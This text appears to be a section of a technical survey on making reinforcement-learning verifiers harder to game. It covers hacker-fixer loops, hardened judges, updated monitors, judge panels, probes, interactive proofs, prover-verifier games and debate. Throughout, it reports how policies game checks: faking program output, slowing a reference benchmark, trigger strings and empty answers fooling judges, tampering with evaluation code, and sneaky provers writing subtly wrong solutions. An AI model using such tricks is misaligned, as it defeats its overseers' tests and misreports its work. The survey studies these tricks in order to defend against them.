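Developers can make a verifier harder to game by attacking it and fixing the flaws they find, by updating it as the policy improves, or by adding checks that make different mistakes. Each approach has reduced errors in experiments, but none fully solves the problem. Fixes can make the verifier reject good work, updating it requires a reliable source of correct answers, and extra model judges tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested few of these defences on a policy during training.

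### Attack and repair

Agents can often game a verifier without seeing its code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. They told three frontier models to pass each task's verifier without doing the task, and the models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A model judge separated the cheating from genuine solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 49 of the affected tasks by hand.

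One task asks for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents swapped the program that reports the resolutions for a script that prints the expected text. Others installed empty packages with the right names, or started a dummy process that looked like the display. A verifier that blocks only one of these tricks is still open to the other two.

Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the repair many times, using three AI agents called the hacker, the fixer and the solver. Their hacker-fixer loop works as follows:

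1. The solver attempts the task honestly, up to four times. The researchers leave out tasks it cannot solve.
2. The hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task. It has three attempts.
3. If an attack succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier to reject it.
4. The solver attempts the task again. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and gives the fixer a record of the failure.
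5. The loop returns to step 2, and stops when all three attacks fail or after ten rounds.

Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs, because many tasks use the same evaluation code.

The researchers tried the loop on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips, and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench. Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the finished verifiers without seeing their code, sometimes with a description of a published exploit:

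| Verifier | Published exploits that worked | Other attacks that worked | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| KernelBench, hardened | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench, hardened and then relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, original | 50% | 39% | 76% |
| Terminal Bench, hardened | 39% | 17% | 65% |

The hardened KernelBench verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt, so its Youden's index was zero. To save compute, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution never used the standard command for loading custom code, so nothing in the loop revealed that the repairs had blocked the command. The researchers then showed the fixer these failures and had it relax the verifier.

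Some of the early protection came only from this excessive strictness. After five rounds, none of Gemini's own attacks worked, but relaxing that version let 61% of them through. The version from round eight stayed secure when relaxed.

On Terminal Bench, where a real solver checked each repair, fewer honest solutions were lost, but some still were. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared a program's gradients with a reference. The test blocked programs that merely reported having finished, but it also rejected valid programs that optimised a slightly different objective. Some of the other newly rejected attempts may have been wrong solutions that the original tests missed.

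Letting the hacker read the code made the repairs much stronger. On one KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by that of the hacker's program. The hacker slowed down the reference and got a reported speedup of 93,862-fold. None of 49 attacks without access to the code found this trick. When the researchers removed both code access and shared repairs, 52% of the published exploits still worked for Gemini, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as it had against the original verifier.

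The loop can repair only the flaws its hacker finds, and some flaws cannot be fixed by changing the verifier. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. In the test environment, a file deleted this way leaves the same traces as one deleted normally, so a test that runs afterwards cannot detect whether the agent overwrote the file.

### Training a judge to reject known tricks

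Repairing a model judge means retraining it. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, used the short trigger strings that had fooled their judges as training data. They built 10,000 examples for each judge. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, which the judge should accept. The rest, which it should reject, were trigger strings alone, trigger strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers.

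They then trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters for 500 steps, using either the original or the hardened version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. Each run produced 8,000 outputs and counted as a collapse if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones:

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs on MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs on GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
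| Precision on MATH | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Precision on GSM8K | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Policy's outputs that were correct, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Policy's outputs that were correct, GSM8K | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The protection extended beyond the strings in the training data. The original judge accepted the most common exploit, an empty answer, 11,594 times across its 20 runs, while the hardened judge accepted it 74 times across its 20 runs. But hardening did not prevent every kind of failure, as the policy's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words in three of the runs with the hardened judge.

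The hardened judge also remained vulnerable to new strings. Li and colleagues repeated their search on two other models and found 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. At least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3 judge on about 10% of the test questions, and the other hardened judges on 9% to 31%. An earlier set of unseen strings had fooled the Qwen3 judge on only 0.4% of questions, though the new set may have done better partly because it was larger. The researchers found no working strings when they searched the outputs that two of the hardened judges were likely to produce.

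The choice of training strings can matter more than their number. Before this training, Omni-Judge, a judge based on a Llama model, was vulnerable to unseen strings on 30.4% of questions. Training on samples from a pool of 265 known strings left the rate almost unchanged, at 32.3%, because a few types of string dominated the pool. Sampling equally from nine types reduced the rate to 10.0%. Training on ten strings chosen for variety reduced it to 4.0%, while training on the ten most effective strings raised it to 98.2%. Each training result comes from a single run.

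The format of a judge's output is a poor guide to its robustness. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns had success rates of up to 77.9% against verifiers that write out an assessment, while specialised verifiers that output only a label resisted them. But Li and colleagues attacked general-purpose judges that also gave one-word verdicts, and most were easy to fool. Training on verification may protect a judge more than the short format does.

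### Using a reward model to find its own errors

Li and colleagues searched for strings that work on many questions. REFORM, a method that Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searches for whole responses that a reward model scores wrongly. It starts from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. To find bad responses with high scores, it takes four steps:

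1. Train a model on the preferences in reverse, so that it tends to write bad responses.
2. Have this model write a response one token at a time, and use the reward model to choose among the likeliest next tokens.
3. Keep the response if the reward model scores it above the one people preferred.
4. Add it to the training data as the worse response of a pair, and retrain the reward model.

In step 2, the method picks the token *w* that maximises

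$$s(w) + \alpha \ln \pi(w)$$

where *s*(*w*) is the reward model's score for the response so far with *w* added, *π*(*w*) is the probability that the reversed model gives to *w*, and *α* sets how much fluency counts. Without the second term, the search tends to produce gibberish. A mirror-image search finds good responses with low scores.

Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5% of the training pairs, which enlarged one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. They then altered test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. The retrained models were more robust on average, but slightly less robust to capitals. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or about three and nine fewer correct pairs out of 512, respectively.

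The reward model finds the candidates, but the label "bad" comes from the reversed model, which learned from human preferences which responses are bad. If the reversed model writes a good response, REFORM trains the reward model to score it too low. Pathmanathan and Huang used two stronger models to measure how often the labels were right, and suggest that people could check the labels before retraining.

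### Why a fixed verifier may wear out

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves. A test suite or rubric only approximates what people want, and people often cannot fully state their wishes until an output violates them. Training rewards the policy for exploiting the gap between the approximation and what people want, and a stronger policy can find more ways to exploit it. The team concludes that developers must keep updating the verifier along with the policy.

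The theoretical support for this claim is weaker than the paper suggests. It cites Skalse and colleagues to argue that hacking is inevitable, but their theorem shows that most imperfect rewards permit hacking, not that training will discover it. It also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour. A verifier can still be right about a particular kind of task. An exact arithmetic checker, for instance, needs no updates however capable the policy becomes. The claim is more convincing for open-ended work such as software, where the team tested it.

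In those experiments, agents repaired bugs in real software projects. The team first removed later versions of the code from each project's history and cut off internet access where the task did not need it. Some attempts still retrieved an existing solution, and these passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation code passed only 41% of the time, which the team takes as a sign that its precautions worked. But the pass rate may also be low because agents tamper mostly when they are stuck on a hard task.

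The team then added a monitor and updated it throughout training:

1. The monitor records every command, file and web page that the agent uses.
2. If the record matches a known shortcut, the agent receives a penalty even if its code passes the tests.
3. At intervals, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts and looks for new shortcuts.
4. The developers add recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list before training continues.

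Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| | No monitor | Updated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored policy does worse on the tests alone. It does better only after the flagged attempts are removed, and the monitor that flagged them is the one the policy trained against. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, attempts using that shortcut would count as clean. An independent review of the "clean" attempts would show how much of the improvement is real. The team also did not compare the updated monitor with one whose list stayed fixed, so the experiment shows that monitoring helped but not how much the updates contributed.

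Changing what the verifier observes can also close off an exploit. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, policies learned to write ever longer code to raise their scores. The replacement judge operates each page in a browser, for example by clicking buttons and filling in forms, and then scores recordings of what happened. With this judge, the policy's outputs stayed about the same length and its test scores were higher.

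Updates can make a verifier worse, too. The team wrote five successive sets of instructions for an agent that evaluates whole software projects. With early versions, the agent often read the code without running it, and sometimes fixed bugs before scoring the project. More detailed instructions raised the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best project from 57.9% to 67.4%, but the share fell to 59.6% with the fifth and most detailed version. Part of that drop may be chance, since there were only about 100 tasks.

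### Training a better checker

An updated verifier can also learn to recognise mistakes that it used to miss. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model finds errors in a solution more easily when it can see a correct one. Their method trains the verifier to do as well without that help:

1. A generator model attempts a hard problem.
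2. The verifier reads the attempt, gives a verdict and explains any mistake.
3. A second copy of the verifier, which also sees the reference solution, assigns its own probabilities to each word of that response.
4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards those of the better-informed copy. It also rewards right verdicts.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B revised its solution each time the trained verifier rejected it, for up to 20 rounds. On science questions that the model usually failed, accuracy was 11.5% without a verifier, 11.4% with an untrained one and 42.4% with the trained one. On mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled, so the revisions were only becoming more convincing to that verifier. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's precision was three to five times higher.

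Wu and Raghunathan also trained the generator inside this loop, starting from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard problems, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. However, much of this kind of gain does not depend on the better verifier. In a comparison that pooled two difficulty levels, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work.

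These results do not show that the trained verifier is hard to game. During the generator's training, the verifier stayed fixed and only gave feedback, while the reward came from an answer key. The generator therefore received no reward for fooling the verifier.

### What anchors a verifier that keeps changing

If a verifier learns only from its own verdicts, it can drift along with the policy, as happened in the experiments with majority voting. Something outside the loop has to show which outputs are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the records of training cannot do this by themselves. The argument compares two cases:

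1. In one case, every output that the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, some of the accepted outputs are wrong.
2. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the policy receives the same rewards.
3. Training then produces the same outputs, updates and records.
4. Any alarm that uses only these records is therefore equally likely to go off in both cases.

No correction based only on the verifier's records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct outputs. More data from the same verifier does not help. The paper's solution is to audit some accepted outputs and use their true labels to adjust each update. In an experiment with a language model, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed this trend. The adjustment works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors.

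The theorem assumes no outside knowledge about which outputs are correct, but every defence described so far uses some. Zhong and colleagues' hacker is instructed not to do the task, so its successes are probably false positives, and the solver supplies examples of honest work. Li and colleagues know that an empty answer is wrong. REFORM relies on human preferences, and Self-Trained Verification on reference solutions. The Qwen team's monitor relies on a reviewing agent's ability to recognise cheating. This is the least reliable of these sources of knowledge because the reviewer is itself a model that can make mistakes.

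Reference solutions are a more reliable basis for training a verifier, but they exist only for problems that someone has already solved. On new problems, a self-trained verifier has to generalise from the old ones. If the policy starts making a kind of mistake that was absent from the verifier's training, the method can't correct the verifier until someone supplies new reference solutions.

Users could continually supply outside information. The Qwen team analysed 125,528 conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of the users' messages expressed disapproval, 3.5% expressed approval, and the rest were neutral. A model trained on this feedback solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. But the feedback depended on a language model's interpretation of the messages,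 and users cannot object to flaws they have not noticed.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

A panel of judges can outvote one judge's mistake only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer.

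Let *k* be the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same questions. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulated panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but made independent errors was right on about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

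The judges' agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight, or combining votes in other standard ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People also disagree on many of the questions, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that differ from the majority's.

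Requiring every judge to approve an output is also less effective when the judges' errors are correlated. If two judges each accept 10% of wrong outputs, both accept 1% of them when their errors are independent, but about 4.5% when the correlation is 0.391. Kohli did not train a policy against the panel, but training would probably favour the shared errors, because an exploit that fools only one judge would receive no reward.

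Two checks of different kinds are less likely to fail on the same outputs. For example, a test suite runs the code, while a monitor checks how the agent wrote it. Chen and colleagues also combined two kinds of check when they added Lean proofs to majority voting.

### Choosing which outputs to label

True labels are an independent check too, but developers can afford only a limited number. In the majority-voting study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labelling 20% of the problems helped only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately.

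A likely reason is that a label changes the reward only where the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 300 of 1,000 problems. Labeling 200 problems at random would correct about 60 of those answers and leave about 240 wrong ones in training. Using all 200 labels on problems where the majority is wrong would leave only 100.

These problems are hard to find without already knowing the answers. Disagreement among outputs or judges can help locate them, but Kohli's results show that it would miss errors on which every judge agrees. A developer could therefore use most of the labels on suspicious cases and the rest on a random sample, which would also give an unbiased estimate of the verifier's error rate.

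### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activations could help identify suspicious outputs. Developers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, on examples of hacking and honest work, then run it as the model produces new outputs during training. The probe could reveal hacking that the model's written reasoning leaves out, much as Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.8 revealed awareness of the grader that the model had not stated.

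Early warning could be valuable because hacking does not always grow steadily. Gupta and Joshi report that when Wu and Tang's policies tried to overwrite their evaluator, the attempts first failed and became less common, then returned and became the dominant behavior. One model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. A developer who watched only successful hacks could have taken the early decline as a sign that the problem had gone away.

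The judge's activations may also help detect trigger strings. Li and colleagues compared activations with and without a successful trigger string in three judges from different model families. A single direction accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in the changes the strings caused. A detector might look for that pattern, but the researchers examined only strings that had already worked and did not test whether the pattern separates them from honest answers.

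A probe still needs outside labels, because the theorem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* covers everything developers can compute from the policy's parameters, including its activations. Without those labels, a probe can show that two kinds of output differ but not which kind is wrong.

Even an imprecise probe could make audits much more efficient. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a hack, and a probe flags 90% of hacks and 1% of honest outputs. Only about 8% of the flagged outputs would be hacks, too few to justify punishing the policy for every flag. But an auditor who checked 100 flagged outputs would expect to find about eight hacks, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of 100. The policy is also under less pressure to evade the probe if it is used only to select outputs for audit than if it is part of the reward.

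### What each defence has been tested on

Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, found that most defences had faced only one kind of verifier error. The defences in this section show the same pattern:

| Defence | Errors in the test | Did a policy train against it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker-fixer loop | Agents' exploits of test code | No | Many agent runs per task, and some honest solutions lost |
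| Judge hardening | Trigger strings and empty answers | Yes | A search for strings and a short fine-tuning run |
| REFORM | Padding, repetition, misspelling and capitals | Yes, with early stopping | About 10% more training data |
| Updated monitor | Looked-up solutions and tampering | Yes | Records and reviews of whole attempts |
| Self-Trained Verification | Flawed solutions to hard problems | Only as a source of feedback | Reference solutions and verifier training |
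| Panel of judges | Mistakes on language questions | No | Nine judgments per output |
| Targeted labels | Wrong majority answers | Yes | True answers to 20% of the problems |

A defence that works against one kind of verifier error may not work against others. A judge trained to reject empty answers will still follow a wrong answer key, and a monitor that catches looked-up solutions will not detect an unintentional bug that the tests miss. Developers therefore need to know which errors their verifier makes before they choose a defence.

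The costs also arise at different times. A developer pays for attack and repair mostly before training, and can reuse the repaired verifier until the policy finds a new exploit. Monitors and panels add a cost to every output. Labels cost the most per output, but a small number may be enough if the developer labels the right outputs. Most developers can't afford to use an oracle in every second step, as Egashira and colleagues had to do to prevent collapse.

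Attacking a finished verifier takes less compute than a training run, but the results can understate or overstate the risk that a policy will game it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, general-verifier resisted at least 96% of attacks with the discovered strings, but all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier generated one in its own reasoning and approved it. Huang and colleagues had trained a different policy against the same verifier without any sign of hacking. Unlike general-verifier, Omni-Judge accepted the strings on almost every mathematics question, but the policy never wrote such strings, and training did not collapse even without hardening.

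Li and colleagues' main training comparison used a small policy, with only 0.5 billion parameters. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy three times against the original judge, which accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong outputs in those runs. All three runs stayed below the threshold for collapse because the larger policy solved more problems and relied less on exploits. They did not train this policy against the hardened judge, so the experiments don't show how much hardening helps when a policy is more capable.

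## Can a model be trained to produce work that is easier to check?

Training can make a model's work easier to check, though it often makes the work less accurate. The strongest guarantees come from verifiers proved sound, meaning that no model, however it was trained, can fool them more than a known share of the time. These verifiers exist only for precisely defined tasks. For other work, researchers train the verifier too or rely on human judgement, and any guarantee then depends on assumptions that current models do not reliably meet.

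### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary proof to a book, which a reader can check but cannot question. An interactive verifier can ask questions, and it can choose them at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them. A good protocol has two properties:

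- Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim.
- Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with more than a small probability, called the soundness error.

Some protocols need only one message from the prover. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices), *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. Freivalds' check tests this without repeating the multiplication:

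1. The verifier flips a coin for each column of *C* and writes down the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, and then *A* by the result.
3. It multiplies *C* by *r* and accepts the claim if the two answers match.

For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the usual way of calculating *C*. A correct *C* always passes, and a wrong one fails at least half the time. To see why, suppose the entry in row *i* and column *j* is wrong, and the verifier has flipped every coin except the one for column *j*. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes row *i* of the two answers by different amounts, so the answers can match for at most one of its two outcomes.

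The soundness error is therefore at most 1/2. If the verifier repeats the check *k* times with new coin flips, a wrong *C* passes only if every check misses the mistake, which has a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{2} = 2^{-k}$$

Ten checks bring this below 0.1%, and twenty bring it below one in a million.

### Why the bound survives training

A soundness error is a bound on the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output. The probability is over the verifier's own coin flips, which happen after the output is fixed. Unlike an error rate measured on samples, the bound holds for every wrong output, including ones that no model has produced yet, so a policy can't learn to produce wrong outputs that pass more often than the bound allows. With 40 checks per output, the chance of even one false positive among R1-Zero's five million training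 outputs would be less than one in 200,000.

The coin flips must stay unpredictable. If the verifier used the same list *r* throughout training, a policy could learn to produce wrong tables that pass with that list. One of the patches in Rajan's audit exploited a similar weakness by detecting the random seeds in the tests.

The checks don't have to be fully independent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove that the bounds still multiply when a prover adapts its answers to earlier questions, as long as each new check has a known chance of catching a false claim regardless of what has happened so far. An average success rate does not establish this condition. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong claims. If each verdict is an independent coin flip, five rounds reduce the error to about 3%. But if the verifier always misses one half of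 the wrong claims and always catches the other half, the error stays at 50% after any number of rounds.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to convince a sound verifier that their answers were correct. The models had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of multipliers, 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so none can be larger than 6. The same reasoning applies to any pair of numbers, so this verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

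A small model with 6.3 million parameters learned the task in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to write proofs lowered the model's accuracy by about one point. The verifier's only errors were rejecting correct answers that the model could not prove. It rejected about 39% of the second model's correct answers but only about 3% of the last model's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only when the verifier accepted its answer, so it could not reinforce a wrong answer. But it took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training on examples, and it needed a model that could already prove some answers.

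The verifier is sound for every pair of numbers, but the model's ability to prove its answers is guaranteed only on average. A user can therefore trust any accepted answer, but may not get one for a given question. Interactive proofs exist for a very large class of problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. But someone has to design a verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each one.

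### Helpful and sneaky provers

Nobody has written a sound verifier for most of the work people want from AI. A prover-verifier game trains one alongside the prover. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 and tested them on simple yes-or-no problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a study from OpenAI, applied the idea to school mathematics. Each round had two stages:

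1. The researchers trained a small verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using solutions from all the previous rounds.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

An answer key determined which solutions were correct. The sneaky solutions then became training data for the next verifier.

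The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) interpret the results as showing a loss of roughly 60% to 80%.

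The game worked when the verifier used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training was unstable. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they did not tune every setting. If they are right, a model is a poor choice to verify its own work in this kind of training.

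The verifiers became harder to fool. To test them, the researchers trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until the fifth round. The researchers acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover. They also prove that a perfect outcome of the game would be complete and sound. However, the proof allows the prover to be any function, and training a neural network may not reach that outcome.

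The game also produces a model that is good at deception. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler with each round, and in a pilot study with some design flaws, people caught fewer of them. A developer could use such a model to train better critics, but would have to keep it away from users.

### Removing the accuracy cost

Kim and Lee avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, and earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. Another translator plays the sneaky role.

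In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver and translators started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of translation because that prover could not reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people, so it is unknown whether anyone would catch more mistakes in them.

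Another problem with splitting the work is that the translation explains the answer but need not describe how the solver reached it. This is fine for checking whether the answer is right, but it would not help someone trying to learn whether the solver had cheated or pursued a different goal.

Both experiments relied on answer keys and covered only school mathematics. The method would be most useful on problems without known answers, but that depends on whether the trained models also write clear, checkable solutions to those problems. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on varied subjects would help, but did not test this.

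### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

Debate uses a second model to find mistakes for the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. One model makes a claim, the other disputes part of it, and they argue over smaller and smaller parts until the human judge can settle the last point. For example, a dispute about a large program might come down to whether one library function returns a certain value, so the judge needs to understand only that function.

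The experimental evidence is mixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, several studies found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Kirchner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which debate did not help people who had little time.

Debate can fail if a flaw in an argument is too hard to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A dishonest model claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. With a fast test, the honest model can detect that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims is false. But finding out which one means factoring the number, which can be practically impossible. The honest model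 then loses the debate because it cannot point to the mistake. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also appeared in experiments with human debaters.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented in 2024, avoids the problem by making the first model write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest model can then win without much more computation than the task requires. But the argument has to be long. In the software example, the model would have to explain every part of the program in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

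Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short by changing the second model's job:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of looking for the false one.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The models repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points if the estimates turn out to be wrong in the direction it named.

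Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while still holding that one is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten points. The prover gains little from that, so it can no longer win the debate by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own against any dishonest prover with a limited amount of extra computation. That amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so an argument can have only a few. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, whereas the soundness of a classical interactive proof holds for every false claim. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.)

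An honest prover wins only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion is unlikely to be wrong when each subclaim is unlikely to be wrong. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* depends on the argument. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. For the claim that most studies show this, *ρ* is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives the claim at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

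The training signal weakens as arguments get deeper. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>d+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is only 1/256. To distinguish a prover that is always right from one that is right 90% of the time, the estimator's error would have to stay below about 0.0004. The computation the estimator needs grows with the inverse square of that error.

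### Can one prover be enough?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether it is realistic to assume, as debate does, that two models are equally capable and at least one is truthful. They designed single-prover protocols for tasks that depend on many human judgements. The prover supplies the judgements, and the verifier asks people to check a small random sample.

This works if the final result would not change if a small share of the judgements, say 1%, were wrong. To change the result, the prover would have to falsify more than 1% of them, and by the 3/*n* rule a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false judgement. The full protocols must also handle judgements that depend on earlier ones and prevent the prover from changing its answers along the way. Some are sound against any prover, while others use cryptography to reduce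 the work and are sound only against provers with realistic computing power.

No protocol of this kind works for every task. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Many safety questions are like this. One harmful clause can make a contract unacceptable, and one security hole can make a program unsafe. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question, which protects against scattered human mistakes but does not make a small sample more likely to include the one bad clause. Prover-estimator debate also loses its advantage over checking everything when a conclusion requires all of its subclaims to be true, because *ρ* then equals the number of subclaims.

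The methods therefore make quite different assumptions:

| Method | Assumption about the judge | Assumption about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Self-proving model | A program that someone has proved sound | A precise claim with a practical check |
| Prover-verifier game | A trained model whose mistakes resemble people's | Known answers for training, and reasons that fit into words |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A person who can judge any single step | An argument that a model can write out in full |
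| Prover-estimator debate | A person who can judge the smallest subclaims | A stable argument whose subclaims the honest prover can answer |
| Single prover with sampled judgements | A person who answers the sampled questions correctly | A result that a few wrong judgements cannot change |

### When the verifier is a language model

A language model used as a verifier is not necessarily sound. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a setup where one model defends an answer and another, acting as the verifier with no special training, challenges it. If the verifier missed each false claim with a probability of at most *q* in every round, the error after *T* rounds would be at most *q*<sup>T</sup>. But the paper notes that nothing ensures this when the verifier is near the limit of its knowledge.

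Zhang and colleagues report how often verifiers accepted the prover's first answer without making it change. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The last column gives Youden's index:

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 66.9% | 14.9% | 0.52 |
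| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 54.2% | 4.4% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% | −0.07 |
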